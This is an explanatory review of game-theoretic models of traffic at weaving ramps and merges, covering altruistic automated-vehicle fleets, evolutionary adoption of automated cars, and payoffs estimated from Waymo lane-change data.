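A weaving ramp is a stretch of highway where an on-ramp is closely followed by an off-ramp, so vehicles joining and leaving must cross paths. Through drivers in lane 1, the lane next to the ramps, can stay and accept the disruption or bypass it by moving to lane 2. *To Stay or to Bypass* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) models this choice for mainline traffic as a whole. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) adds automated vehicles that try to reduce everyone's delay. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates each vehicle individually.

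Let $x$ be the share of lane 1's through vehicles that stay. The neighbouring traffic consists of entering vehicles, exiting vehicles and through vehicles already in lane 2, with shares $n_{\text{enter}}$, $n_{\text{exit}}$ and $n_2$ that add up to 1. With the values that Wang and colleagues fitted, the costs of staying and bypassing are

$$J_S = 1.255x + 1.138\,n_{\text{exit}} + n_{\text{enter}} + x\,(n_{\text{exit}} + n_{\text{enter}})$$

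$$J_B = 2.384(1-x) + n_2 + (1-x)(n_2 + 3.094\,n_{\text{exit}})$$

The terms before the brackets with several $n$'s measure crowding in the lane, and the last term in each line measures conflicts between vehicles changing lanes. The largest coefficient, 3.094, applies when bypassing vehicles meet exiting vehicles coming the other way.

If each kind of vehicle makes up a third of the neighbouring traffic, the costs become $J_S = 0.71 + 1.92x$ and $J_B = 0.33 + 3.75(1-x)$. Both equal 1.85 when 59.4% of drivers stay, which is the Wardrop equilibrium. The total cost to everyone on the ramp, including the entering and exiting vehicles, is lowest when 62.5% stay. Selfish drivers bypass slightly too often because they ignore the trouble they cause in lane 2.

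By these formulas, however, moving from 59.4% to 62.5% reduces the total cost by only 0.14%. The reduction is larger when lane 2 is busy. If 80% of the neighbouring traffic is already in lane 2 and the rest is split evenly between entering and exiting, the selfish share is 82%, the best share is almost 100%, and moving from the selfish share to the best one reduces the total cost by about 5%.

Even these savings are uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose the coefficients so that as many as possible of 415 runs in the traffic simulator SUMO would be equilibria. The model's predictions of the share of drivers who stayed in their lane were then within about 1.6% on average under the same conditions, and within 11% when speed limits, gaps or aggressiveness changed. But these tests covered only lane choice, and the fit didn't use delays. Wang and colleagues wrote the cost formulas for entering and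 exiting vehicles, which help determine the best share, by analogy. The model is also meant for free-flowing traffic and leaves out queues, which are the main reason people worry about weaving ramps.

### Why the equilibria coincide

Paul and colleagues gave each vehicle its own probability $\pi$ of staying. After every round, the vehicle updates it by a replicator rule:

$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \eta\,\pi(1-\pi)(J_B - J_S)$$

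The step size $\eta$ was 0.08. In the example with equal thirds, if every vehicle stays half the time, the cost of bypassing is 0.53 higher than the cost of staying, so each vehicle raises its probability of staying from 50% to 51.1% in one update.

When all the vehicles are selfish and start alike, their average follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5.67\,x(1-x)(0.594 - x)$$

The merging game has the same equation when vehicles can't see their roles, with 13 in place of 5.67 and 3/13 in place of 0.594. In both cases, an action becomes less attractive as more vehicles choose it, so the population settles at a mixture of actions.

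The weaving ramp is also a potential game. Its potential is the function whose slope is $J_B - J_S$, which here is

$$\Phi(x) = 5.67\left(0.594x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\right)$$

This curve has a single peak, at 59.4%. The two lanes are equally good there ($J_B = J_S$), so the peak is the Wardrop equilibrium and also the symmetric Nash equilibrium. It is evolutionarily stable because any group that stayed more often would make staying the worse choice. The replicator rule reaches this equilibrium from any mixed starting point, since $\Phi$ rises at a rate of $x(1-x)(J_B - J_S)^2$, which can't be negative.

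The weaving ramp is simpler than the merging game with visible roles because all the drivers making the choice are in the same position. In the merging game, the potential has a peak for each convention, and the traffic's history determines which one it reaches.

### Altruistic vehicles and the flat phase

To make a vehicle altruistic, the model replaces its own cost with a weighted sum:

$$\cos\theta \cdot (\text{own cost}) + \sin\theta \cdot (\text{cost that one more such choice adds for everyone})$$

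A selfish vehicle has an angle $\theta$ of 0°, and a fully altruistic one has 90°. Human drivers are selfish in the main model. One might expect each altruistic vehicle to help a little, but Wang and colleagues proved that at first they make no difference at all. These are the phases for equal thirds:

| Altruistic share of lane 1's through vehicles | Who stays in lane 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
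| Up to 59.4% | All the altruists and some human drivers | Same as with no altruists |
| 59.4% to 62.5% | All the altruists and no human drivers | Falling |
| Above 62.5% | Some of the altruists | At its minimum |

Suppose 30 vehicles in 100 are altruistic and always stay. If human drivers kept to their old habits, staying would become slightly more costly, so more of them bypass until 59.4 vehicles in 100 are staying again. As the altruistic share grows, the number staying remains the same until no human drivers are left in lane 1 to move out. In a numerical example with different traffic, Wang and colleagues found that costs began to fall when about 60% of vehicles were altruistic and stopped falling at about 70%. When the traffic included several degrees of selfishness and altruism, costs began to fall at about 75%.

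The ramps that would benefit most from altruistic vehicles also need the largest share of them. In the example with a busy lane 2, nothing improves until 82% of the vehicles are altruistic.

#### A thousand vehicles

Paul and colleagues simulated 1,000 vehicles. With only human drivers, the share that bypassed matched both the equilibrium formula and a separate SUMO simulation to within 1–2%. This confirms that individual vehicles can reach the equilibrium by adjusting on their own. It is weaker evidence about real roads, because the cost formulas had been fitted to SUMO.

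The three phases also appeared in the simulation, which is reassuring because the convergence proof doesn't really cover mixed traffic. The proof assumes that all vehicles keep nearly the same probability of staying, but altruists drift towards always staying while human drivers bypass more. If the assumption held, 30% altruists would raise the share that stays from 59% to about 61%, and there would be no flat phase.

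To test how traffic adapts, they suddenly raised lane 2's share of the neighbouring traffic from 33% to 60%. Traffic settled again within a few rounds of lane choices when at least 70% of vehicles were automated, and in about 30 to 40 rounds when 40–50% were. For commuters who pass the ramp once a day, 40 rounds would be two months of working days. They report that traffic reached the same new equilibrium whatever the share of automated vehicles. The theory predicts this only when that share is below the first threshold, which would be about 72% after the shock if the remaining traffic was half entering and half exiting.

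Vehicles that pooled their noisy measurements of the traffic came closer to the ideal result than vehicles relying on their latest reading. But after a shock, the pooled data were out of date, and recovery could take hundreds of steps. Discounting older measurements by 5% or more per step cut recovery to a few steps.

#### Who bears the cost

Lane 1 is the worse lane once the human drivers have left it. In all-human traffic, every driver has a cost of 1.85. With equal thirds and 62.5% altruists, the cost is 1.74 for a human driver, 6% lower, and 1.91 for an altruistic vehicle, 3% higher. As the altruistic fleet grows further, some of its vehicles can bypass too, but the fleet is on average worse off than in all-human traffic until it makes up about 95% of vehicles.

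Paul and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone bears the same cost and approaches 1 when one vehicle bears it all. It was about 0.014 for a fully altruistic fleet and 0.009 for fleets with mixed levels of altruism. Differences this small can still matter, because the gap between 1.91 and 1.74 gives a coefficient of only about 0.02, and in that case the same vehicles always lose.

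The extra benefit of full altruism also seems too small to justify it. If every vehicle in a large enough fleet has an angle of 45°, the share that stays is two-thirds of the way from the selfish level to the best one. Total cost is quadratic in this share, so the fleet gets eight-ninths of the possible saving. With equal thirds, the cost gap between the lanes shrinks from 10% to 6.5%.

### The fleet operator as Stackelberg leader

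In Wang and colleagues' model, the operator is a Stackelberg leader and the whole population of human drivers is its follower. The operator predicts the Wardrop equilibrium that the drivers will reach for each share of its vehicles that stays, and chooses the share with the lowest total cost. In Paul and colleagues' model, the operator sets only the altruism angle, and its vehicles then adapt at the same time as the human drivers. The operator is still a leader if it chooses the angle by predicting where that adaptation will end, but the study tries out different angles and doesn't solve for the best one.

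Either way, the operator has to commit to its vehicles' lane choices, because once the human drivers have moved to lane 2, each altruistic vehicle could lower its own cost by following them. In the merging game, the leader goes first and gets a payoff of 2, whereas the operator leads here by accepting the lane with the higher cost for its vehicles in order to lower the total cost. It cannot affect the total while its fleet is below the first threshold.

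A company might have other aims. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, describe a fleet that minimises

$$\lambda_H T_H + \lambda_F T_F$$

where $T_H$ is the human drivers' total travel time and $T_F$ the fleet's. With weights of 1 and 1, the fleet serves everyone, as the altruistic vehicles at the weaving ramp do. With 0 and 1 it is selfish, and with −1 and 1 it tries to slow human drivers down while saving time itself. They cite earlier work in which some plausible fleet objectives made traffic worse for human drivers.

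This fleet follows the human drivers, choosing its routes after they have chosen theirs. Jamróz and Kucharski warn that a fleet acting as an optimal Stackelberg leader might have to randomise its routes heavily from day to day, which would probably cause chaos. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a city can work out a fleet's routes from total traffic counts if it knows the fleet's size and objective and the fleet is more selfish than altruistic.

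### Controlling the merge as well as the lane

Automated vehicles could save more time by coordinating their merges than by choosing lanes well. *Game-theoretic decision-making and motion control for connected and automated vehicles* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates merges onto a multi-lane freeway, with a controller that optimises both the merging order and the vehicles' speeds. With only automated vehicles, the average speed on the ramp was up to 124% higher than with only human drivers, and fuel use fell by 17.5%.

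The merging game between these vehicles can have several Nash equilibria, and Zhan and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to analyse which states are stable and how the traffic moves between them. In the two-car merging game, this analysis would rule out the mixed equilibrium but leave both conventions, so a controller would still need a rule for choosing between them. The evolutionary analysis also may not explain the large gains, because the ramp in the human baseline was badly congested, and vehicles that coordinate their order and speed would probably relieve that congestion whichever method they used to choose an equilibrium.

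### Can automated cars gain a foothold?

If human drivers learn that automated cars give way, people may not want to buy one. Bitar, Watling and Romano (2022), in *How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?*, treat this as an evolutionary problem in which types of vehicle "reproduce" through sales and driving styles through imitation. When two vehicles meet at a junction, each can facilitate (offer to share priority) or escalate (try to force its way through). Human drivers always escalate against automated cars, which always back down. These are the average payoffs:

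| | Against a human driver | Against an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| **Human driver** | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Automated car** | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The first automated cars meet almost only human drivers, so they average −0.20 against the humans' −0.15 and disappear. Letting automated cars communicate raises their payoff against each other to 0.30, but they seldom meet while they are rare. Even if they were common, they would earn 0.05 less than human drivers against either type. Bitar and colleagues therefore add a subsidy that is largest when automated cars are rare and stops when they reach half of all traffic. With the subsidy, automated cars spread, but their share stabilizes at about 50% because human drivers regain their advantage when the payments end.

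In this model, any two vehicles are equally likely to meet. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Spatial Parameters in Modelling the Evolutionary Interaction*, Bitar, Watling and Romano (2023) instead placed vehicles on a 50-by-50 grid of regions, each dominated by one type. In every generation, a vehicle from each region makes a short random trip and has six encounters on the way. Each region then adopts the type of the region with the highest accumulated payoff among itself and its immediate neighbours.

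In both sets of payoffs, human drivers average 0.15 against each other and 0.325 against automated cars, which average 0.025 in those meetings. Automated cars average 0.30 against each other in the harsher set and 0.325 in the milder one. In a well-mixed population, human drivers would outcompete automated cars under either set. On the grid, an automated car deep inside a cluster meets mostly other automated cars and averages about twice the payoff of a human driver who meets only other humans.

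Automated cars survived all 300 generations in 26 of 81 runs with the harsher payoffs and 47 of 81 with the milder ones. They did best when they started in one large cluster and made short trips. When the same number of cars was split into six clusters, they died out in every run. With the milder payoffs and medium-length trips, a single cluster needed at least 40 regions to survive, so 25 regions, or 1% of the grid, was too small a start. Bitar and colleagues suggest introducing automated cars as local fleets, such as shuttles in a town centre, perhaps with human through-traffic banned.

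The payoffs are invented, so the threshold of 40 regions has no direct meaning for a real city. Accumulating payoffs also helps established clusters, because one bad generation can't erase a long record of good ones. The more robust general point is that cars that do well among others of the same type benefit from being concentrated. This also applies to the altruistic vehicles at the weaving ramp, where a fleet spread thinly over many ramps might be below the first threshold at every one.

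### What recorded lane changes reveal about the payoffs

All these models use assumed payoffs. Chung and colleagues tried to estimate payoffs from real traffic, using 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records Waymo's automated cars and the vehicles around them in several US cities. In 5,397 of these lane changes, both drivers were human. In 1,706, a human driver moved in front of a Waymo car, and in 533 a Waymo car moved in front of a human driver. None involved two Waymo cars.

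Chung and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the lane changers into two groups by how they moved. The group they call cooperative took 4.6 seconds on average and crossed at a shallow angle, while the group they call defective took 3.6 seconds and moved more sharply. They sorted the vehicles behind the gap in the same way. The cooperative ones slowed by an average of 5 m/s, though some may have been slowing for other reasons, such as a traffic light ahead. Waymo cars were cooperative more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes (69% against 58%) and when another vehicle moved in front of them (33% against 26%).

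Each driver's payoff was assumed to depend on 11 quantities measured before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps. The payoff coefficients were then fitted so that a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) best matched the observed behaviour, which gave a payoff table for every event.

A payoff table is a social dilemma for a driver if mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or an even chance of exploiting the other driver or being exploited, but the driver still has a reason to defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other driver does. In a Stag Hunt, it is better only if the other driver defects, and in Chicken, only if the other driver cooperates.

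| Game, as each driver sees it | Lane changer | Vehicle behind the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag Hunt | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| No social dilemma | 7,367 | 6,788 |

In no event was the game Chicken for both drivers.

#### Does this rule out the merging game?

The merging game is a game of Leader, so the scarcity of Chicken is little evidence about it. If yielding counts as cooperating, the merging game fails the test for a social dilemma because mutual yielding is worth −1, less than the 0 for yielding alone. Any real lane changes with its structure would be among the thousands in the bottom row, and the study doesn't count them separately.

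The classification has a deeper problem. A driver's choices depend only on the difference between their two payoffs for each action of the other driver. Suppose we add 5 to both of the merging vehicle's payoffs when the mainline vehicle yields, so that going is worth 7 instead of 2 and yielding is worth 4 instead of −1. Going is still better by 3, so every predicted choice stays the same, but for the merging vehicle the game is now Chicken and counts as a social dilemma. We therefore can't tell these games apart from observed choices. The fitting method penalises large coefficients, but this only narrows the range of possible payoffs. The share of events that count as social dilemmas, about 4% for lane changers and 11% for the vehicles behind, may partly reflect where the fitting program happened to stop.

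The data can show more reliably whether a driver prefers to match the other's action or do the opposite. In Chung and colleagues' payoff table for one event between two human drivers, the lane changer does better by matching and the driver behind does better by doing the opposite. That game has no pure Nash equilibrium and, because the roles are visible, no evolutionarily stable strategy. Some lane changes may therefore have a different structure from the merging game. But the dataset contains only completed lane changes, so it can't show how often a driver wanted to change lanes but gave up, which is what Yield means for the merging vehicle.

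#### Repeated encounters

In the simulation based on these payoffs, each of 400 vehicles on a grid always cooperates or always defects. At every step, the program picks a recorded event at random, and each vehicle plays that event's game with its neighbours in both roles. Each vehicle may then copy the strategy of a neighbour of its own type, human or automated, and is more likely to do so if that neighbour did better. At the start, 51% of automated vehicles and 42% of human drivers cooperate.

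Cooperation in the whole population rose whether automated vehicles made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. When each vehicle played with everyone up to three cells away, all 20 runs ended in full cooperation. At a 20% share, automated vehicles changed little unless the program occasionally reshuffled the grid, probably because they had few of their own type to copy. The payoffs between two automated vehicles were guesses, since the data had no such encounters. The copying rule also compares vehicles with different neighbours, so its results depend on payoff levels that the observed choices can't determine.

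The vehicles in this simulation also couldn't learn a convention, because each had to behave the same way in both roles. That restriction excludes the only stable outcomes of the merging game with visible roles.
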